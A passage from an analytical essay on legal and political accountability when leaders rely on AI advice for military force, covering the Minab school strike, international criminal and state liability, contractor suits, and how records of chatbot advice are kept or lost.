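There is little public evidence that officials used AI as an excuse. Trump blamed Iran, and by June he was saying "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", admitting a problem without saying whose it was. This shift is close to the staged retreat that Hood and colleagues proposed, and it did not involve blaming software. Crootof warned in April that it would be tempting to blame the technology if investigators confirmed that it was involved, but so far no senior official has publicly done so. The anonymous officials who told Bloomberg about overreliance on AI may have wanted to shift blame to it, but they mentioned failures by people in the same account.

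Trump did use AI defensively in another way. In a summer interview with Fox News, he suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated". He was using AI to cast doubt on the evidence against the United States, rather than blaming it for the deaths. An official can do this whether or not a model was used in the decision, and it can hinder a forum's first task, which is to find out what happened.

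The remaining claim, that attention to AI hid human decisions, was true only briefly. Crootof makes a similar argument, that the integration of AI matters less than a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and the removal of safeguards that the previous administration had introduced. In the first days the public did focus on Claude, when it would have been better to ask how old the database was. But within two weeks newspapers had reported that the data was outdated, and by summer they had reported the ignored warnings. Questions about Maven also drew attention to human decisions, because they led reporters to ask how long people had spent reviewing each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever produced it.

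Secrecy has hidden more than the focus on AI has. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command has held it since. The third stage of the damage assessment, a fuller review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. One of Cohen's sources linked the delay to events in 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme and the head of the agency responsible for the review later lost his job. A US official disputed that explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review and took time because the failures went back years.

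In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Crust News. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Two dozen Democratic senators had demanded an unclassified account in the summer. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but the State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible.

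Trump therefore made the clearest attempt to shift blame for the Minab strike, by accusing a foreign government. That explanation failed within days, and delay has served the administration much better. Nine months after the strike, Americans had voted in a national election without an official account of it, and press reports named no commander or official whom the Pentagon had disciplined. Republicans lost seats in that election, and Trump and his vice-president conceded that the war had probably contributed. But voters were judging a long and unpopular war, and the people of Minab cannot learn from the result which official ignored which warning.

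## Whether relying on AI advice changes legal liability

Legal liability is narrower than political blame, because a court needs a legal rule, a defendant within its jurisdiction and proof. Suppose the families of the forty sailors who died in the island strike try to bring a case, and the president's lawyers reply that an AI adviser had warned of a landing. That could be a good defence for the president against a criminal charge, but it would help the state less, and in many cases no court would hear it.

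### A state's honest mistake

International law treats what a president or an army does in an official capacity as an act of the state. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats attribution as a central question about military AI. Attribution can be hard when a machine acts alone, but it is easy when an AI only advises, because a person still gives the order. If a president orders a strike after a warning from an AI model, the strike is an act of the state, just as it would be if the warning had come from a spy.

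It is harder to decide whether the strike was unlawful. The United Nations Charter prohibits force against other states except in self-defence or when the Security Council has authorised it. Self-defence requires an armed attack, though some governments hold that an imminent one is enough. The island president was defending against an attack that appeared in a model's answer but was not real.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser to the US National Security Council, concludes in a policy brief in Erskine's collection that AI errors in the resort to force will probably be wrongful unless the state made "an honest and objectively reasonable mistake" or has another recognised excuse. The mistake is honest if the leaders believed the attack was real, and objectively reasonable if a careful government with the same information could have believed it too.

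Deeks mostly discusses autonomous defences, such as armed underwater vehicles that mistake passing warships for attackers, but presumes that the same test would apply if a decision-support system led a state to use force. The state would have to prove that it met the test. Even if it did, it might still owe compensation, though lawyers disagree about this.

The exception is disputed. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. But in 2003, ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice held that a state claiming self-defence must prove that an attack took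 place, and has no margin of discretion over whether force was necessary. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* also takes the stricter view. It argues, based on state practice, that responsibility depends on whether a state caused the use of force, although most commentators think the state must have intended it. On that view, the island state broke the law however careful its president was.

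Under Deeks's test, the result would depend on the details. The president's lawyers could cite the model's successful tests on similar naval movements, a radar track that fitted its answer, and the few hours left before dawn. The other side would cite the engineer's note that the model often mistook rescue operations for attacks and, if staff had it on file, the ferry's distress call. The president might never have seen the note or the call, but that matters less for the state, which can hardly call a mistake reasonable when its own offices held the information that would have corrected it. Even if the warning had been true, force would also have had to be necessary, and the president could have telephoned the neighbouring government first.

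Deeks would expect a careful state to go beyond ordinary testing before relying on AI for such decisions. The state should demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and test it against an opposing system run by its own forces or an ally. If governments think this exceeds what is reasonable, Deeks proposes adopting a higher standard, "abundance of caution". The brief also recommends that defence ministries write contracts that give them a clear view of a system's data, training and limitations. A government that bought a model without asking about its weaknesses would struggle to show later that it had used the model reasonably.

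A state could also plead that an enemy had tampered with the model's data. International law excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply, but not if the state contributed to the situation or had accepted the risk. Such tampering, called data poisoning, is a well-known danger, so the plea would probably fail if the government had left its model unprotected.

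The neighbour must decide how to respond long before any court rules. Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and advises governments not to replace people with systems that are no more accurate. So telling the neighbour "the model advised it" might make retaliation more likely, especially if the president could not explain the model's mistake.

### A crime for leaders

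The International Criminal Court tries individuals. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, includes one crime that only leaders can commit, the crime of aggression. Article 8 bis defines it as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that manifestly violates the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. The accused must have been in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action.

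The statute lists an attack on another state's fleet as an act of aggression. The president holds the kind of position the crime requires, but the aide who pasted the model's answer into a briefing does not. Unlike most ways of assigning blame for a bad strike, a charge of aggression therefore can't fall on a junior employee. But a single missile strike might not be grave enough to count as a manifest violation.

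Prosecutors would also have to prove the president's state of mind. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. For aggression, the court's Elements of Crimes require the accused to have been aware of the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter. The accused need not have evaluated whether it was legal.

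The island president meant to fire the missile but believed that an attack was coming. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A president who sincerely believed an absurd answer from a chatbot might therefore escape conviction, while the state would be responsible for the strike under Deeks's test. Judges may still treat the answer's absurdity as evidence that the president did not really believe it.

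Advice about the law gives much less protection. Suppose the president asked the model whether the strike would be lawful and received the answer yes. Under Article 32, a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is generally no defence, whether the mistaken advice came from a model or an attorney general.

Officers also could not claim that they were obeying the model. Article 33 gives a narrow defence to people who follow orders from a government or a superior, and software is neither. They could invoke the president's order, but only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

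All of this assumes that the court has jurisdiction, which it often lacks over aggression. When a member state or the prosecutor starts the case, Article 15 bis excludes aggression by nationals of states outside the treaty, such as the United States, Russia and China. Member states can also opt out. The Security Council can refer a case without these limits, but any of its five permanent members, including those three, can veto a referral.

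### War crimes and command

The president could face a war crimes charge if the strike broke the rules on how states fight. A warship is normally a lawful target once fighting has begun, so the island strike could be an unlawful way to start a war without being a war crime. If the model had instead labelled a passenger ferry as a troopship, the target would have been civilian. Intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime, but a president who believed there were soldiers aboard would not have intended that.

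Prosecutors might then turn to command responsibility. Article 28 makes superiors criminally responsible for crimes by people under their control if they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. This applies to military commanders if they knew or should have known about the crimes, but to civilian superiors only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A president who directs the armed forces might count as effectively acting as a military commander, and so face the "should have known" test.

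Article 28 applies to crimes by forces or subordinates, and a model can't commit a crime. The article's "should have known" standard therefore doesn't make a leader liable merely for never asking how often the model was wrong. If the naval crew honestly believed that the ferry was a troopship, they probably committed no crime either, in which case the president wouldn't be liable under this article. Command responsibility would apply more naturally if officers were knowingly firing on civilians whom a model had marked as fighters, and their superiors let them continue.

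Armed forces often hold their own members to a stricter standard. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another. The navy relieves her of command because she answers for the ship even when she isn't on the bridge. Filler applies the same principle to AI and compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to firing on an unverified report. This is a good rule for deciding who should keep a command, but a criminal conviction requires proof of a guilty mind.

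### Judged on what they knew

In autumn 1944, a German army under General Lothar Rendulic retreated through Finnmark in northern Norway and destroyed homes and villages so that Soviet troops could not use them. The Soviet pursuit that Rendulic feared never came. In 1948 he was among the defendants in the Hostages trial before an American tribunal at Nuremberg. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records his defence that military necessity required the destruction, given the situation "as it then appeared to him".

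The tribunal acquitted Rendulic on this charge, though it convicted him of other crimes. It held that he might have misjudged the situation, but could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) connects it to the standard of the "reasonable commander" and to decisions made in good faith on intelligence that later proves outdated or false.

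The rule fits AI advice well, because a false warning from a model is a kind of false intelligence. It protects a leader from being judged on facts learned later, such as that the ships were looking for a ferry. But an honest conclusion can still be unreasonable. The tribunal emphasised what Rendulic could honestly conclude, while later lawyers have mostly also asked what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available. AI adds to that information. If a program had flagged that the shipping data was three days old, a reasonable leader would have had to consider the flag, and one who ignored it could lose the rule's protection.

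### When a known error rate becomes recklessness

A person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Recklessness is more blameworthy than negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. A leader who knows that a model makes mistakes is not reckless just for using it, since human advisers make mistakes too.

The error rate can itself mislead. Let b be the share of tense situations that are really the start of an attack, d the share of real attacks the model detects, and f the share of harmless situations in which it gives a false warning. The chance that a warning is true is

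d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model detects 95% of attacks and gives a false warning in only 2% of harmless situations. If one situation in 200 is a real attack, then 1,000 situations include five attacks. The model detects nearly all of them but also raises about 20 false alarms among the other 995, so only about 19% of its warnings are true. If one situation in ten is a real attack, perhaps because the neighbour has already massed troops, about 84% of its warnings are true.

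So the same model can justify a strong belief in one crisis and a weak one in another. A president who had heard only that false alarms were rare might not realise that four warnings in five were wrong, and would then be negligent at most. If the intelligence chief had explained the calculation and the president struck anyway, the president would have taken the risk knowingly. Whether the risk was also unjustifiable would depend on how dangerous it was to wait. An 81% chance of killing people over a false alarm is very hard to justify when there are hours to spare and a working telephone line to the neighbour, and somewhat easier when a missile might land in four minutes.

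Recklessness may still not be enough for a conviction. Even knowing that there is an 81% chance of error falls short of knowing that a consequence *will* occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges of the International Criminal Court read Article 30 as excluding recklessness. Other courts have accepted less, so a leader's conviction could depend on which court hears the case. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Red Cross's study of customary law and the jurist Antonio Cassese took the same position. The American armed forces generally read "willfully" more narrowly, to mean deliberately.

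### The argument in 2026

The Minab school strike made this disagreement public. Most participants agreed that using outdated target data probably broke the duty to take feasible precautions, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target. A breach of that duty makes the state responsible, but it isn't automatically a war crime.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of the intent the Rome Statute requires if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It also says command responsibility is unlikely to apply. However, it describes conscious disregard as the alternative to knowledge for commanders, while Article 28 applies that test only to civilian superiors. It calls dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, since negligence can be enough. But only uniformed service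 members can face that charge, so it could not be brought against a president or defense secretary who had pushed for faster targeting.

Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, is more willing to infer a guilty mind. Bo accepts that failed precautions alone are not a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo writes that the failure in Minab was so obvious that it would be difficult to argue that the people responsible had not at least consciously accepted the risk. Bo may be inferring too quickly that they noticed what they should have noticed. Kumar is more cautious and treats recklessness as something investigators still have to establish. More than 100 American experts in international law took a similar position in a joint statement in April.

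AI matters in this debate mainly because it affects what counts as a reasonable precaution. Bo points out that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to set them up properly could itself break the law. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that AI could instead lower the standard. If armed forces get used to approving thousands of targets in a few days, lawyers may begin to judge whether a commander was "reasonable" by that pace, and excuse mistakes that a slower process would have caught. They also say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard rather than an accident.

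Heads of government rarely approve individual targets, so these arguments apply more directly to commanders. But the worry about a shifting standard also applies to decisions to resort to force. If most governments began acting on AI warnings within minutes, a leader who did the same could call it normal practice. Deeks's proposal for a higher standard would help only if governments adopted it before that happened.

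### Advice from lawyers, experts and models

Domestic courts have long dealt with people who say they followed advice. In American criminal cases, a defendant can cite a lawyer's advice to show that they did not break the law wilfully. They must usually have sought the advice before acting, told the lawyer all the important facts and followed the answer in good faith. In 2005, Congress gave a limited defence to officials who had detained and interrogated suspected terrorists, and made reliance on legal advice an important factor in assessing it. The defence still failed if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the practices were unlawful.

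Company law is a closer parallel for factual advice. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. In the 1985 case *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation. Delaware's Supreme Court denied them this protection because they had not asked how the chief executive arrived at the price.

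These rules don't bind a president deciding on a strike, but they show what judges look for when someone claims to have relied on advice. A leader who relied on an AI model could meet some of the conditions. Officials could choose the model carefully and test it on the kind of question at issue, and the leader could give it the important facts and ask what its answer depended on. As with moral blame, relying on the model would be easier to defend for interpreting a radar track than for assessing a foreign government's intentions.

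Good faith is harder to show when the advice comes from a chatbot. A president who dislikes a lawyer's opinion can look for another lawyer, but that takes time and leaves witnesses. The same president can quickly reword a question to a chatbot five times and keep the answer that recommends a strike. Unlike a chatbot, a lawyer or intelligence chief also risks their career by giving the answer the president wants. Chatbot companies commonly warn users to check the output, which makes it harder to claim that checking seemed unnecessary.

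Courts have so far been unsympathetic to people who blame a chatbot. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Both cases were small, and the users had plenty of time to check what the chatbot produced, but the rulings suggest that judges will treat a model as a tool of whoever relies on it.

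### Why the leader may never reach a courtroom

An American president would seldom need to cite AI advice as a defense against criminal charges. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from the attempt to overturn the 2020 election, the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. For other official acts they have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. Presidents have no immunity for unofficial acts.

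The Supreme Court did not decide which category covers an order to attack another country. Such an order is almost certainly official, so the president would have at least a presumption of immunity. Judges may not examine a president's motives when they separate official acts from unofficial ones, so it would make little difference whether the president had studied the model's warning for hours or used it as a pretext. *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) also protects presidents from lawsuits for damages over their official acts.

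Aides and officers don't share the president's criminal immunity, though a president can pardon them for federal crimes. In the early republic they could also be sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) describes how Captain Little seized a Danish ship on the orders of the secretary of the navy. In 1804 the Supreme Court held the captain personally liable because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed, even though he acted "with pure intention". Today a federal statute usually makes the government the defendant instead of the employee, and the government keeps its immunity for discretionary decisions and for combat in wartime.

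Courts outside a leader's own country offer little more accountability. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that serving foreign ministers, like heads of state and government, are immune from criminal proceedings in foreign national courts. Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes official immunity before the International Criminal Court, but that court relies on states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, despite the court's warrant.

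### Suing the company

The company that supplied the model has no presidential immunity, so it may be the easiest party to sue. But American government contractors have a defence of their own. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, a design the government's contract had required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier escapes liability under state law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

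*Hencely*, decided six to three in April 2026, limits this protection for contractors. A Taliban operative working for a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan killed five people with a suicide bomb, and a wounded soldier sued the contractor for poor supervision. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. The majority also noted that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock model, or for a defect that the government's specifications did not cover.

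A general chatbot looks like a stock model in this sense. If a defence ministry bought one and it confused rescue fleets with invasion fleets, the supplier would probably struggle to use *Boyle*. The defence would be stronger for a custom version whose data and warning thresholds officials had approved, if the company had disclosed the known risks. Many contracts will fall in between, with the government specifying what the system must do and the company deciding how to train it. In the majority's example of an air conditioner, the government specifies only the cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

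The company could lose this defence and still win the lawsuit. The sailors' families would have to prove that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused the deaths, and the company would argue that the president made an independent decision. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that such trials could draw juries into judging military decisions, because contractors will try to blame the military. Similarly, a company defending its AI model might argue that the president had ignored the model's warnings, and a court with no power over the president could end up hearing evidence about how the president used the advice.

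People also disagree about how much responsibility vendors should carry. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a confrontation over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for military AI. An article in Lawfare argues that private companies should not be expected to guard against inappropriate military use. That seems right about policing a government's decisions, but it is a weaker argument against holding a company responsible for a defect it knew about and concealed.

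The EU's AI Act does not cover most of this area, because it excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private companies. A company that sells a general chatbot in Europe still has duties under the Act, but a defence ministry's use of that chatbot to assess an invasion falls outside it. The exclusion removes some relevant safeguards. Suppliers of high-risk civilian systems, for example, will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Even without the exclusion, the Act would not by itself give the sailors' families a claim for damages, because it is mainly a regulatory law.

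### The same warning from a human

If a human intelligence chief had given the island president the same false warning, the strike would still be an act of the state, the president's honest belief would still be a defence to aggression, and the same immunities would apply. The main difference is that investigators could question the chief and prosecute the chief for lying. With a model, they would have to reconstruct its answer and look for fault among the people who built, chose and used the model. AI can therefore make liability harder to prove and make it less clear what counts as a reasonable mistake, but most of the barriers that protect a leader long predate AI.

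Legal barriers stopped two cases over leaders' use of force, neither of which involved a language model. In 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that American officials had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners said the intelligence was wrong and sued the United States. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because ruling on it would have meant second-guessing a decision that the Constitution leaves to elected leaders. In 2017 the High Court in London blocked a former Iraqi general's attempt to prosecute Tony Blair over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because aggression is not a crime in English law. Neither court decided whether the leader had been right to believe the intelligence.

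## What records of AI advice are kept, lost and disclosed

Investigators can judge how a leader used AI advice only if somebody saved the advice and can show where it came from. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report, unaware that a chatbot had supplied its main finding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

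### How the label disappeared

An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference may be small. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a former senior official who described the government's internal tools as mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". At this stage the analyst knew that the answers came from a model, and a saved copy of the conversation would have made that clear to anyone else.

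The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Some of the record of where the finding came from could already have been lost at this stage. Unless the answer tied each claim to a document, a reader could not tell which claims came from an intercept, which came from a web page and which had no source.

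The finding lost its label as a model's output when the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report. The analyst may not have meant to hide anything. The format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), and decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format.

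The report then circulated through the military, and commanders treated it as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors. Officials may have learned about the chatbot from a log, in which case good record-keeping prevented the boarding, or by asking the analyst, in which case preventing it depended on one person being available and honest.

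As far as is known, this report reached commanders and not the president. A presidential briefing would have added at least one more rewrite.

American intelligence agencies already had a rule that could have kept the label in place. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons. The directive also exempts free public tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else, so it is unclear whether it applied to this analyst. Typing secret intelligence into a free public chatbot would presumably have broken other rules, though.

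Another ODNI standard, signed in December 2024, covers how analysts should cite public and commercial information, including material from generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so analysts have to give readers enough detail to judge what the tool contributed. But the underlying directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, applies only to the types of product that agencies designate, so a hurried report of another type could fall outside it.

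Software at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, automatically labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" and states whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or both, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know this so that they could ask further questions. The label would be harder to apply to a report that a person and a chatbot had written together. It could also be lost if an aide copied a single sentence into a briefing.

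### A strike nobody can classify

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that machine-learning software had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

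Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

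If the second answer is right, the first is only weak evidence that AI was not used. An investigation will find no indication of AI if nobody looks for it, and Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments without finding one that examined the targeting technology. The second answer might mean that nobody kept a record, or that a record exists somewhere the spokesperson could not search. Either way, al-Rawi's family still does not know whether AI was used.

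This case shows how a government can announce in general terms that it uses AI and still be unable to say, two years later, whether AI played a part in a particular death. It reveals little about how a president consults a chatbot, because the software detected objects in images and was used by targeting staff.

### What a full record would hold

A screenshot of the final answer is a poor record of AI advice, because the answer depends on things that the screenshot leaves out.

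| Part of the record | What outsiders miss without it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, earlier messages and the operator's hidden instructions | Whether the question was neutral or leading |
| Documents the user attached and the system retrieved | Whether the model invented a fact or repeated a false one |
| Model version and settings | Which of several different systems gave the answer |
| Every answer, including discarded ones | How often the user asked before accepting an answer |
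| Who saw the answer, and in what form | Whether an aide removed a warning |
| The time of each step | Whether the advice came before or after the decision |

Asking the question again won't reliably recreate a missing answer, because a model's answers vary, as the Department of the Interior (2026) reminds its staff. The company may also have replaced the model since, and the web pages it searched may have changed. According to Pangea Research, the ODNI standard requires analysts to keep a copy for at least one year of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions. That minimum is short for a war, because inquiries can begin years later. The British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq began in 2009 and reported in 2016.

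Some U.S. government bodies already ask for partial records of AI use. The U.S. Geological Survey asks its scientists to disclose the name and version of an AI tool and the date they used it. U.S. Army guidance (2025) makes the owners of Army systems responsible for capturing the records those systems generate, including prompts and AI-generated content. The guidance covers Army headquarters and commands but does not list joint organisations such as Special Operations Command Pacific.

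The hardest thing to record is who saw the AI's answer, because software can log the person who typed the question but not a minister who read the answer on paper. If a leader asks the model directly, one saved conversation may be nearly the whole record. But if the advice comes through staff or an intelligence agency, someone must also link the conversation to each document that used it, and those documents may be held by different agencies at different levels of secrecy.

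### What officials must keep

Two main laws govern these records in the US federal government. The Federal Records Act covers departments such as the Pentagon, and the Presidential Records Act covers the president, the vice-president and the staff who advise them, including the National Security Council.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains how the Act applies to prompts, outputs, audit trails and software. Using AI does not automatically create a federal record, so agencies have to look at how staff created, kept and used the material. According to FedScoop, they do not have to keep what staff produced for "personal convenience".

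A summary of the memo by Qflow, a software company, describes the test in more detail. A prompt becomes a record once an agency's system has captured it and somebody has circulated it or used it for official purposes. An output becomes a record once the system has captured it and somebody has used it for official business. Search results that the agency never acts on are not records.

This is sensible for most office work, since archives don't need every request to shorten an email, but it works less well for decisions about force. Suppose a defense secretary asks a chatbot five times whether a blockade would succeed and passes on only the fifth answer, the first optimistic one. On Qflow's reading, the four pessimistic answers might not be records, although a sceptical senator would most want to see them. The formatting request in the ship case could also look like a matter of convenience,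 even though the label disappeared at that step. The Archives could fix this by requiring agencies to keep the whole conversation if any part of it contributes to a decision on using force.

The memo doesn't cover the president's own conversations. Under the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after Watergate, records of those conversations belong to the public if they relate to official duties. The president must also ensure that the office's decisions and deliberations are adequately documented. A president who asks a chatbot how a foreign population would react to a raid is fairly clearly creating a presidential record, even on a personal phone.

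On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and wrote that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* replies that presidents had traditionally followed the law without serious objection and that almost no scholar had questioned it.

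Historians and watchdog groups sued (Shaub, *A New Low?*, 2026). On 20 May Judge John Bates held that the Presidential Records Act was likely constitutional and that the White House's new guidance to staff probably broke it (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). His preliminary order required most staff in the Executive Office of the President to comply from 26 May (The Standing, *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional*, 2026). The order helps only when staff know about a record, and if a president uses a chatbot alone, nobody else may know about the conversation.

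British law leaves more to the judgement of departments. Under the Public Records Act 1958, they must select the records worth keeping permanently and normally transfer them to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. The Act does not oblige a minister to document every conversation. Under Cabinet Office guidance from 2023, ministers and officials who use private channels such as WhatsApp should copy significant government information into official systems. They decide for themselves what is significant, including when a message is embarrassing.

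### Private accounts, deletion and company logs

Both American laws restrict the use of private accounts for official messages. Officials must either copy such a message to an official account when they send it or forward it there within 20 days. But both laws define electronic messages as those used for "communicating between individuals", so a lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, which is not an individual. The official could still have to preserve the conversation as a record, but the 20-day deadline wouldn't apply. The National Archives' *AC 03.2026* (2026), which reminds agencies of their duties, refers them to an earlier memo on messaging apps, which were designed for people talking to each other.

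Deletion settings can erase a conversation before anyone thinks to ask for it. OpenAI normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, and temporary chats expire on a similar schedule. In the ship case, about five months passed between the spring operation and CNN's report.

The company that runs an AI system may hold the only record of the system's advice, and a court can sometimes order the company to keep it. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's general duty to preserve them ended that September. The order did not cover OpenAI's Enterprise customers or customers whose contracts barred it from storing any of their data.

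Governments have good reason to want such contracts, because foreign spies would want a vendor's log of a president's questions. The vendor may also see nothing when a model runs on a classified network. In both cases the government has to keep its own log, because no outside copy will exist. If the leader's own office controls that log, the office can lose it more easily.

### WhatsApp and Signal

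When ministers conduct official business through a convenient private tool, access to the records can end up in dispute. In 2023 the chair of Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, Heather Hallett, demanded Boris Johnson's complete WhatsApp messages and notebooks from his time as prime minister. The Cabinet Office wanted to remove material it considered irrelevant and took the inquiry to court. In July the High Court ruled that the inquiry could demand the material and decide for itself what was relevant.

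Some messages were already lost by the time of the ruling. Technicians could not recover about 5,000 messages on Johnson's old phone from the first months of the pandemic, and he said he did not know why. Rishi Sunak, chancellor at the time, told the inquiry that he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's former first minister, said she had put anything important on the official record, but she had deleted her messages, so the inquiry could not check this directly.

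In the American precedent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in March 2025 to tell other senior officials about imminent strikes in Yemen. The national security adviser had mistakenly added a journalist to the group chat. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December that Hegseth had sent the times of the strikes from his personal phone two to four hours beforehand, which broke Pentagon policy. Hegseth's office also failed to keep the messages as federal law required.

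Hegseth declined an interview and handed over only a few messages, so the investigators relied largely on screenshots that *The Atlantic* had published. They might have had almost nothing to examine if a journalist had not been added to the chat by accident.

These cases apply fairly well to AI advice because they involve real ministers in real crises, and someone who used WhatsApp for convenience would open a chatbot on a personal phone for the same reason. But a WhatsApp group leaves copies on several phones, so other participants can hand over messages that one has deleted. Apart from the leader, only the company that runs a chatbot can produce a copy of the conversation.

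### Who can obtain the records

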